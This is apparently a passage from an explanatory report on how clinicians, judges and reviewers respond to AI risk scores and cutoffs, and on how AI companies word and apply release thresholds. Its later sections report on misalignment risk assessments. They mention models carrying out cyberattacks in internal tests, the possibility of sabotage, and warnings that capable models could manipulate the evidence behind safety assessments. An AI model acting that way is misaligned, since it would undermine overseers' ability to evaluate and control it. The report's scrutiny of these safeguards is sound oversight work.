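Wrong estimates hardly affected the advanced residents, but they lowered the rate at which early residents chose the correct next step by 32 percentage points. In malignant cases, the early residents chose correctly about half as often. The falls in benign and intermediate cases were also large but not statistically significant, because each figure for one case type is based on only 25 answers.

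The early residents also had more confidence in the wrong estimates, with a median of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 1 among the advanced residents. After adjusting for case type, the odds of an advanced resident following a wrong estimate were about a tenth of those for an early resident.

All the residents saw an AI estimate in every case, so the study does not show how they would have done without one. The 32-point gap combines any help from correct estimates with any harm from incorrect ones. The sample is also small, and the residents answered an online form without supervision or time pressure.

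Dusunceli Atman and colleagues conclude that AI influences decisions about the next step more than the choice of category. Overall accuracy did fall further for the next step (16.7 points) than for the category (10.7 points). They also report that, when the estimate was wrong, residents who had chosen the right category picked the wrong next step in 19.4% of cases, while the opposite mismatch occurred in only 4.3%. But their totals for wrong estimates were 101 correct next steps and 93 correct categories out of 150, so a correct next step with a wrong category must have been the more common mismatch.

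### Did the residents see a cutoff?

The residents saw a percentage and a written "AI interpretation", but no BI-RADS cutoff. The researchers sorted the percentages into their own low (0–32%), intermediate (33–66%) and high (67–100%) bands. A 30% risk falls in the low band, although it is far above the BI-RADS threshold for a biopsy.

The mismatch makes the results harder to interpret. In a malignant case, the appropriate estimate was at least 67%. Lowering it by the median of 41 points would leave at least 26%, still above the 2% cutoff for a biopsy. A resident who believed the wrong number and applied the cutoff would therefore usually have made the right decision. The early residents who went wrong must have used the number differently. They may have thought 26% sounded low, or they may have followed the written interpretation and paid little attention to the number.

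The intermediate cases had the opposite problem. The correct category was 3, meaning a risk of at most 2%, but the "right" estimate was between 33% and 66%. A resident who took an estimate of 45% literally would have chosen category 4B, and the researchers would have counted that as a mistake.

The study is good evidence that a misleading AI statement can mislead inexperienced doctors. It can't show how doctors respond when a score crosses a cutoff, because the residents never saw a cutoff, and the one they had learned in training conflicted with the scale behind the estimates.

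### Wrong categories in mammography

An earlier experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), tested suggested categories without a risk score. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 real mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

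Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

These falls are much larger than those among the residents, and experience protected the radiologists less. The tasks differed in many ways, so the reason isn't clear. The radiologists read images, whereas the residents received reports that already described the findings. A suggested BI-RADS category also directly answers the question the radiologists faced, while a percentage still has to be turned into a category. Advice may influence clinicians more when it leaves them less to work out, which would fit the crisis hotline experiment, where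 instructions influenced clinicians more than flags did.

The percentage of correct ratings doesn't show how many patients would have received the wrong care. A radiologist who chooses category 2 instead of 1 makes a mistake, but the patient gets routine screening either way. Choosing 3 instead of 4 crosses the 2% cutoff and delays a biopsy. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so this experiment has no unaided baseline either.

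Because the AI was simulated and wrong in 30% of the later cases, the results are weak evidence of how often doctors make such mistakes with a working system. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 Swedish women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, so doctors may well be vulnerable to a system's errors and still do better with it overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews both studies and concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single or limited studies that can't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

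Two newer studies suggest smaller effects on each decision. Radiologists in Milan followed deliberately wrong recommendations in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, ten residents read mammograms first without AI and then with it. The AI changed the category they assigned in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, residents usually said they trusted the AI, not that they had seen something new in the image.

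### False alarms on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, check 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries that can burst. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with marks from commercial software and once without. The software had raised a false alarm on ten of the scans, usually by marking a normal loop or branch of an artery as an aneurysm.

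The radiologists rated each location from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". The table shows their ratings at locations where the software gave a false alarm. Each group gave 30 ratings with the marks and 30 without.

| Experience | Certain of no aneurysm, without AI | Certain of no aneurysm, with AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, without AI | Recommended a follow-up MRI, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
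| Inexperienced | 19 | 7 | 9 | 21 |
| Moderate | 18 | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Very experienced | 19 | 19 | 8 | 6 |

False alarms more than doubled inexperienced readers' recommendations for another MRI. The changes among moderately experienced readers were not statistically significant, and very experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm exactly as often with the false alarms as without them.

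With only three people in each group, one unusual reader could account for much of a difference between groups. The 30 ratings also aren't independent, because the same three people gave them. The lack of change among very experienced readers is encouraging, but it doesn't show that specialists in general are unaffected by false alarms.

The software also helped the inexperienced readers. Across all the scans, they found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and 100% with it. Their share of correct results for patients without aneurysms fell from 81% to 66%, though the drop could have been due to chance. Several readers thought missing an aneurysm was much worse than raising a false alarm, and someone with those priorities could reasonably accept the extra MRIs.

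Two radiologists gave a different reason for following the marks, saying they would feel compelled to arrange follow-up for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that a mark unsettles the doctor who referred the patient, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it. These comments fit the blame explanation in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a mark can change the decision without changing the radiologist's view of the scan.

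### When the score is too low for a mark

Software that marks suspicious areas needs a cutoff to decide which marks to display. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten breast screening readers from Britain's National Health Service used a commercial system that scores areas of a mammogram from 0 to 100. The system marked only areas that scored 10 or more, so an area that scored 9 looked the same as one that scored 0.

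The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI and then the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Readers' median detection rate for these cancers fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

However, the readers did not always follow the marks. In 14 cases where the AI had marked something harmless, the median share of correct decisions rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly identified a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them, even though the scores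 were high enough to trigger a mark.

Both changes could also mean that readers had become less willing to recall women in the second round. Everyone read without AI first, so the study can't separate the effect of the AI from other changes between the rounds. Still, the fall of 32 points is large, and these were experienced readers. Experience may help a radiologist dismiss a false alarm, because the mark draws attention to something the radiologist can check, but nothing prompts a second look when there is no mark.

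### Numbers and published cutoffs

Of these experiments, one on British general practitioners (GPs) comes closest to testing a number against a published cutoff. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidelines for the health service, sets a referral threshold of 3% for suspected cancer. In *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions* (Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi, 2022), 157 GPs read 20 descriptions of patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. They estimated each patient's risk and said how inclined they were to refer the patient. They then saw an algorithm's estimate and could change their answers.

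The GPs changed how inclined they were to refer in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. They were more likely to change a decision after underestimating the risk than after overestimating it. According to *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection*, they were reluctant to withhold a referral even when the algorithm's estimate was below 3%. This may be because a GP who follows a low score and misses a cancer could have to justify the decision, whereas referring too many patients uses up appointments. The GPs may also have thought 3% was too high a cutoff for referral.

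That second possibility is hard to check by asking doctors where they would set the cutoff. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* cites evidence that doctors' intuitive estimates of their thresholds don't match the thresholds at which they treat patients. *Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, a follow-up to the GP experiment, also used the 3% threshold to judge whether GPs made more appropriate referrals after seeing the algorithm's output. Neither study was designed to compare GPs who saw the cutoff with GPs who saw only the number.

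An AI can also show a category and a percentage without showing the cutoff. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) gave student and qualified radiographers an AI verdict of "pathology" or "no pathology" on X-rays, with a percentage for the AI's confidence. The model classified an X-ray as abnormal if it estimated the probability of abnormality to be above 50%. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong, which happened in 9 of the 21 examinations. It also did not improve students' accuracy on X-rays that showed pathology.

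| Study | What clinicians saw | Role of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | risk percentage and written interpretation | none shown, and the bands conflict with BI-RADS |
| Dratsch and colleagues | suggested BI-RADS category | only implied by the category |
| Kim and colleagues | marks on a scan | only implied by the mark |
| Taib and colleagues | marks on areas scoring 10 or more | decides which marks appear |
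| Rainey and colleagues | yes-or-no diagnosis with a confidence percentage | decides the diagnosis |
| Kostopoulou and colleagues | risk estimate | national guideline sets 3% for referral |

Some hospitals use AI scores with explicit action thresholds. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes a system at Stanford Hospital that calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. When the score reaches 65, the system alerts the patient's nurse and doctor, who are supposed to meet and go through a checklist. In local testing, only about one in five patients above this cutoff deteriorated within the period the hospital cared about, and the cutoff caught about one in five of all the patients who deteriorated in that period.

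Staff may have good reason to hesitate over such an alert. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared several warning scores in 362,926 patient encounters. A score that staff can work out by hand predicted deterioration better than the AI score used at Stanford.

### Treatment jumps at round numbers

Doctors used cutoffs long before AI, and hospital records suggest that these cutoffs affect who gets treated. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, studied intensive care records that one hospital system collected over three decades. They looked for sudden jumps in patients' risk of death at particular test values, and for cases where the risk fell as test results got worse.

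The researchers used a model that estimates a separate risk curve for each factor, such as age or a blood test result, while adjusting for the others. The curves can take any shape. At each possible cutoff, they tested whether a jump or a straight line through the same region fitted the data on deaths better. They also checked whether treatment changed at the same values.

Creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, is one of the clearest examples. Use of continuous dialysis rose sharply at 3 milligrams per decilitre and again at 6. Patients with levels between 3 and 5 had the highest risk of death, and the risk fell at higher levels. The pattern for sodium was similar. Treatment with water and electrolytes increased at 150 milliequivalents per litre, and patients above 155 were less likely to die than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range.

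Kidney function is almost the same at a creatinine level of 2.9 as at 3.1, so illness alone is unlikely to explain a sharp rise in dialysis at 3. Lengerich and colleagues suggest that treatment has lowered the risk for the sickest patients, and that some patients with lower readings might also benefit from treatment. Some of these patterns have faded. Sudden rises in the risk of death at ages 50, 55 and 60 became smoother in the newer data, but the one at 80 remained.

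These records are observational, so they can't prove that the cutoffs caused harm. Patients on either side of a cutoff may differ in ways the records don't capture. People with long-standing kidney failure, for instance, can have very high creatinine without being acutely ill. Dialysis also has costs and risks, and treating more people earlier might not help them. The records also don't show why doctors changed treatment at these values. They may have been following a protocol, or found a round number easier to remember and defend.

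Old cutoffs can also distort AI scores built from hospital records. Suppose the untreated risk of death is 5% for each milligram of creatinine, and doctors give everyone at 5 milligrams or above a treatment that halves the risk. Patients at 4.9 have a risk of 24.5%, while patients at 5.1 have a risk of about 13% with treatment. A model trained on these outcomes would give patients at 5.1 a lower risk score. If the hospital then reserved the treatment for patients whose AI score was above 20%, it would treat the patient at 4.9 and withhold treatment from the patient at 5.1, whose untreated risk is 25.5%.

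## How far do the findings apply to AI scores compared with deployment thresholds?

The findings apply fairly well to operating thresholds, the cutoffs at which a running AI system flags individual cases, because people who review flagged payments or scans are in much the same position as a judge or hotline screener who sees a risk score. The findings apply less well to release thresholds, which govern whether and how a company deploys a model. Companies make few release decisions, usually write the thresholds themselves, and rarely have a single score to compare with a cutoff. No published experiment seems to have studied people making these decisions, so applying the findings to them is an inference.

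### What a flag means at different cutoffs

Suppose an AI system scores 10,000 payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. With a low cutoff, it catches 90% of the fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones, while with a high cutoff it catches 70% and wrongly flags 2%.

| | Low cutoff | High cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments flagged | 90 | 70 |
| Honest payments flagged | 990 | 198 |
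| Total flags | 1,080 | 268 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 26% |
| Fraudulent payments missed | 10 | 30 |

Every payment has the same score in both columns, but a flag is about three times as likely to be right at the high cutoff. With no other information, a reviewer who would block any payment with at least a 20% chance of fraud should block flagged payments at the high cutoff and let them through at the low one.

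Reviewers who have learned from experience that a quarter of flags are right will trust them too much if the company lowers the cutoff without announcing it. The lower cutoff adds 812 flags, of which only 20 (2.5%) are fraud. Reviewers who see only the flag can't tell these payments from the 268 that the high cutoff would also have flagged.

The chance that a flagged payment is fraudulent can also change while the cutoff stays the same. If fraud falls from 1% of payments to 0.5%, the high cutoff flags 35 fraudulent payments and 199 honest ones, so only 15% of flags are correct. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, people misjudged what an AI's message implied even though its cutoff did not change. Reviewing a live system is harder because both the cutoff and the amount of fraud can change without the reviewers knowing.

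### When flags multiply

A low cutoff catches more fraud only if people act on enough of the flags. Suppose reviewers have time for 214 investigations and pick flagged payments at random. At the high cutoff, they can investigate 80% of the flagged payments and will find about 56 cases of fraud. At the low cutoff, they can investigate only 20% and will find about 18. To find 56 at the low cutoff, they would need to investigate about 670 payments.

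People may also become less willing to act on each flag. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model this for judges who use a risk tool. They define responsiveness as the probability that a judge follows the tool's recommendation when the judge would otherwise have decided differently. In one version of the model, responsiveness falls as the judge sees more high-risk predictions. In its simplest form,

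$$J = b - a\,s.$$

Here $J$ is the judge's responsiveness, $b$ is its starting level, $s$ is the share of past cases in which the judge saw a high-risk prediction, and $a$ sets how quickly responsiveness falls as $s$ rises. If $b$ is 0.6 and $a$ is 0.3, a judge who sees the tool's prediction in every case follows 54% of conflicting recommendations when the tool rates 20% of defendants as high risk, and 42% when a lower cutoff raises that share to 60%.

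This would also make some trials misleading. A judge who sees the tool in a random half of cases sees half as many high-risk predictions, and so follows 51% of conflicting recommendations instead of 42%. Suppose the tool is stricter than the judge in 20% of cases and never more lenient. The trial would then show that the tool makes about 10% of decisions stricter, but it would make about 8% stricter if the court used it in every case.

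Raji and Liu also consider the opposite model, in which judges pay more attention to a tool the more often they see it. A trial that shows the tool in half the cases would then understate its effect. In a third model, judges respond less to the tool as they see it make more mistakes, which they can do only if they learn how cases turn out.

To illustrate the first model, Raji and Liu ran simulations with data from the Dane County bail trial, varying the tool's cutoff between scores of 3 and 6. At lower cutoffs, the tool recommended strict treatment more often and had a smaller measured effect on decisions. The share of correct decisions hardly changed.

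The simulations don't show that real judges behave this way, because Raji and Liu built the falling response into the model. They also note that the evidence is mixed, and that some studies find overloaded decision-makers rely too much on an algorithm. A company that lowers its cutoff therefore can't assume reviewers will become more sceptical. They might approve whatever the system suggests because they have no time to check it.

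### When nobody looks below the cutoff

Some proposed systems would use a cutoff to decide which cases a person sees. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) examines a "rule-out" policy for breast screening, under which radiologists would read only the mammograms that score above a cutoff. The researchers applied an AI model, Mirai, to 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women who were diagnosed with cancer within a year, and worked out what would have happened under two possible cutoffs.

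| | Cutoff of 0.05 | Cutoff of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms that nobody would read | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Unnecessary recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |
| Net extra missed cancers, if radiologists do better on the rest | 0 | 121 |

The third row is a fairer measure of harm than the second, because radiologists had missed some of these cancers anyway. The last row assumes that radiologists with fewer mammograms to read would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in those mammograms. Bernstein and colleagues chose 30% only as an illustration, and the true figure is unknown. By their numbers, it would have to be at least 23% for the lower cutoff not to increase the number of missed cancers. Radiologists might also recall more healthy women if they knew that the AI had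 already removed the safest cases.

The cutoff of 0.20 comes from a standard formula, Youden's J, which maximises the share of cancers caught plus the share of cancer-free mammograms ruled out. Bernstein and colleagues call it "mathematically optimal", but the formula contains a value judgement. There were about 131 cancer-free mammograms for every one with cancer, so the formula counts one missed cancer as equal to 131 unnecessary readings by radiologists. Someone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than that should choose a lower cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.20 would save about 400 readings for each additional missed cancer that radiologists would otherwise have caught.

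The scores are also easy to misread as probabilities of cancer. Only 2.2% of the mammograms that scored above 0.20 were from women with cancer. A hospital that set its cutoff at the level of risk it considers acceptable would therefore get a very different policy from the one it intended.

In the British experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers could still notice a cancer that the AI had left unmarked. Under a rule-out policy, no reader can override the decision for a patient below the cutoff, so the people who set the cutoff decide for all these patients in advance.

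### How companies word release thresholds

Release thresholds usually describe an ability in words, so there is no scale on which to mark a cutoff. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July 2026, has four:

- Known weapons. The model can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
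- New weapons. The model can stand in for the few experts able to develop new weapons of this kind.
- Sabotage. The model has enough access and independence that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.
- Automated research. The model can do the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up.

Only the last threshold is defined with numbers. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, as long as automation plausibly explained much of the increase and progress seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if computing power and better algorithms together normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, they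 would have to produce a gain of about 81-fold.

Applying this threshold still requires someone to decide how to measure progress, how fast it would have been without AI, and how much of the difference to credit to automation. Anthropic says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Until 2024, Anthropic's policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from each threshold, on the grounds that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative.

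The resulting documents are very different from a bail report that shows a risk score. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Its case rests on eight main claims, such as that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", so a reader has to weigh an argument rather than compare a score with a cutoff.

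OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define their main thresholds in words. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" level for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" level for models that could create new ones. An internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework add something closer to a cutoff on a score. Its tests have an alert threshold, meant to warn before a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the dangerous level.

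### Who decides whether a model has crossed?

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The officer is in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and makes judgement calls about what it means. The two propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company.

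The board and the trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models pose similar risks. An outside review is compulsory only if Anthropic both concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and removes important information from the public report. Whether an outsider must check Anthropic's judgement about the threshold therefore depends largely on that same judgement. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, calls the automated-research threshold "a very high bar". The trust can request a review at any time but had not done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

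Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to attach firmer consequences to crossing a threshold. An earlier version allowed the company to deploy a model only if its abilities were far enough below the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Since February 2026, the policy has instead paired each threshold with the company's own plans and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic doesn't promise to follow alone.

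Anthropic still makes some firm commitments. If it has a model above the research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if its safeguards fall short of those of competitors that have all made a strong safety case. Both promises depend on how well Anthropic knows what its competitors are doing.

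### Three close calls

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, its policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain the main risks from misalignment and how it had reduced them. Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It still published a sabotage risk report, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Being close to the threshold therefore led to much of the work that crossing it would have required.

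Anthropic argued in its risk report that the risk from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

The threshold for new weapons is less reassuring. According to The Next Web, it used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons. In May 2026, Anthropic changed it to cover AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report then said that the company's models might significantly help people trying to develop these weapons but did not meet the new threshold. The same evidence could well have put the models over the old threshold.

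Anthropic says that the new wording matches the threat more closely. This may be true, because a model can help an expert team a great deal without replacing the expert the team lacks. But the company changed the threshold when its models were close to the old one, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it corrected a mistake or avoided an inconvenient result. Kentucky's legislature also made a policy choice when it set its cutoff, but the judges who decided the cases could not change it.

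The third case is the threshold for a doubling of AI progress, which Anthropic revised in July 2026 to cover situations where AI greatly speeds up research while something else slows it down. For example, if AI tools double the pace of progress but a chip shortage halves it, overall progress is unchanged, so under the revised wording the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic explains that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress could be evidence that the trend will continue.

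A month later, Anthropic reported that progress had not yet doubled but that it was less confident of this than before, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

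Better tests might not have settled the matter. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model did too well for the results to show the upper limit of its abilities, which is what a release threshold depends on. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, but based this partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

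Outsiders also see less of the evidence than the company does. Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the published version leaves out most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic removed it because, it said, it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning behind them. Even METR and Anthropic's own researchers, who had the private data, were unsure how to interpret much of it.

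### METR's review of the misalignment risk

In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned models from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE attributed the change to recent security incidents, including cyberattacks Anthropic's models carried out during internal tests. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's conclusion for METR in October.

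Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples withheld from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

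The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement. If the risk is low because the models can't do much harm, it could rise with the next model even if nothing else changes. A judge who releases the right defendant for the wrong reason may get the next case wrong, and a company may likewise get its next assessment wrong if it reached the right risk level with methods that wouldn't have caught a higher one.

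In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after its feedback.

### Which findings carry over to release decisions?

The finding that a reference point makes a number easier to interpret probably carries over to AI scores better than the others. Few board members, officials or journalists can tell whether solving a certain share of biology questions makes a model dangerous, just as few homeowners can interpret a radon reading. A cutoff would help them, though it could also lead them to exaggerate small differences near the line. It would help the company's own researchers less, because they have seen many models' scores.

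The jumps found at court cutoffs are harder to apply to AI deployment thresholds. They come from thousands of cases with scores on both sides of a line, whereas a company might release only a few major models in a year. People deciding whether to release a model also have options that judges lack. A bail judge who disagrees with a recommendation to detain has to override it, and the override appears in the records. A company can conclude that the model is below the threshold, choose another test, or revise the threshold's wording. It could therefore report that it never overrode a threshold even if the threshold had little influence on its decisions.

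Fear of blame could make an AI company more or less cautious. If it released a model above its own published threshold and the model then caused a disaster, it would face severe criticism. That should make it reluctant to release, as in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, but it also gives the company a reason to conclude that the AI hasn't crossed the threshold. Caution usually protects a bail judge from blame, but for an AI company it has visible drawbacks, including lost revenue and the chance that a competitor releases first.

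The evidence on human discretion is also mixed. Colorado's child protection teams did well without a cutoff, partly because they knew about the current allegation, which was not in the algorithm's data. People inside an AI company likewise know a lot that no test measures, such as how the model behaves in months of daily use. But most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than a simple ranking, even though they decided hundreds of cases.

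People have far less opportunity to learn from release decisions. If each of ten releases carried an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, there would still be an 82% chance of no catastrophe, and the people who approved them might conclude that their judgement was sound. If they held a model back, they would never find out whether it would have caused harm. Companies could learn from smaller incidents, but perhaps not much about rare disasters.

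Research on automation bias may become more relevant as AI does more of the assessment. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the misalignment assessment by Claude, the company's own model. Anthropic warns in its policy that more capable systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. The experiments with doctors suggest that people can accept wrong AI advice even in their own field, but none of those experiments involved an AI that might have an interest in the answer.

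### Should release thresholds be binding?

The best argument for a binding threshold is that the pressure to release is greatest once a model is ready. A company that commits earlier doesn't yet know which product it would have to delay, or how far ahead its competitors will be. A firm rule also lets other people plan around it. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees almost always describing the policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy is designed around flexibility.

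This history also weakens the argument, because a company can loosen or drop a threshold it adopted voluntarily. Such a threshold constrains the company only as far as changing it is embarrassing or slow, so it may give people false confidence. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, although several made only minor changes.

Anthropic's main argument against binding itself is that if one company paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models, and any competitor could make the same claim. It is also not an argument against a rule that binds every developer. Anthropic itself says that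 the best way to apply its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant companies.

A stronger reason for caution is that the threshold may be in the wrong place. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help. The company later decided that these abilities, at the level first considered, didn't justify those safeguards, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that leads to more testing. If the rule had been impossible to change, it could have diverted effort from more serious risks. A county's grid can also recommend cash bail too readily, but officials there can compare thousands of outcomes before they adjust it.

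Thresholds that only inform decisions may also encourage honesty. If crossing a threshold forces a company to stop, its staff have a strong incentive to find that the model hasn't crossed it. That incentive is weaker if the company only has to explain itself. GovAI points out that under the new system, Anthropic can signal that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high, even if it goes ahead. Critics can fairly reply that such an admission does little good if it doesn't lead to any action.

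A company could also commit to a procedure instead of an outcome. It could promise an outside review whenever a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, and let the reviewer decide whether "plausibly" applies. Anthropic's current rule requires a review only after the company concludes that a model has crossed. If METR's reading of the August evidence is right, the looser rule would already have required one. An outside review wouldn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but the people under the most pressure to release it would no longer be the only ones judging the closest cases.

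## How can a score and its cutoff be presented so that people use both well?

No single way of presenting a score works best everywhere, and researchers have tested most of the proposed remedies only in laboratory tasks. Giving advice only where people need it looks promising, as does sending disagreements to a second person who hasn't seen the score. Asking people to judge a case before they see the score has helped little by itself. Rules on overrides could cancel the benefit of a good display, because they change how hard it is to disagree with the score, but nobody seems to have compared such rules in an experiment.

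### Giving a recommendation less often

McLaughlin and Spiess show that if judges find a recommendation to detain harder to go against than a recommendation to release, the tool should recommend detention less often. Their proof covers small extra losses and assumes that the judge's private information is independent of the algorithm's.

In their example with two random numbers, the outcome is bad whenever the judge's number and the tool's number add up to at least 1. The judge is again the one who gives the two kinds of error weights of 1 and 3 and has a personal threshold of 25%.

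Suppose the tool recommends detention whenever its number is above 0.5, and the judge's own number is 0.1. The outcome will be bad only if the tool's number is at least 0.9, which happens in a fifth of the cases where it recommends detention. The risk is therefore 20%, and the judge should release the defendant despite the recommendation. A judge who always follows recommendations to detain for fear of blame will wrongly detain this defendant.

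The table gives the expected loss per 1,000 defendants for that fearful judge and for one with no extra losses. In the last two rows, the tool displays "don't know" when its score falls between two cutoffs. Because this message makes no recommendation, neither judge risks blame for going against one.

| What the tool says | Cutoffs | Loss, judge with no extra losses | Loss, fearful judge |
|---|---|---|---|
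| nothing | – | 375 | 375 |
| release or detain | 0.50 | 188 | 219 |
| release or detain | 0.57 | 191 | 214 |
| release, don't know or detain | 0.33 and 0.67 | 125 | 139 |
| release, don't know or detain | 0.36 and 0.73 | 127 | 136 |

Moving the single cutoff from 0.50 to 0.57, the best value for the fearful judge, reduces that judge's loss by only 5. Adding the neutral message, with the best cutoffs for each judge, reduces the fearful judge's loss by 78 and the other judge's by about 63. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having three messages instead of two, which give the judge more information about the tool's number, and only about 15 comes from relieving the fear of blame.

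The fearful judge who sees the neutral "don't know" message still can't tell whether the tool's number is 0.37 or 0.72. If the tool showed the exact number, either judge could add it to their own and never make a mistake. A "don't know" option is therefore better than a crude recommendation, but in this example the full score would be better still.

### When hiding a score can help

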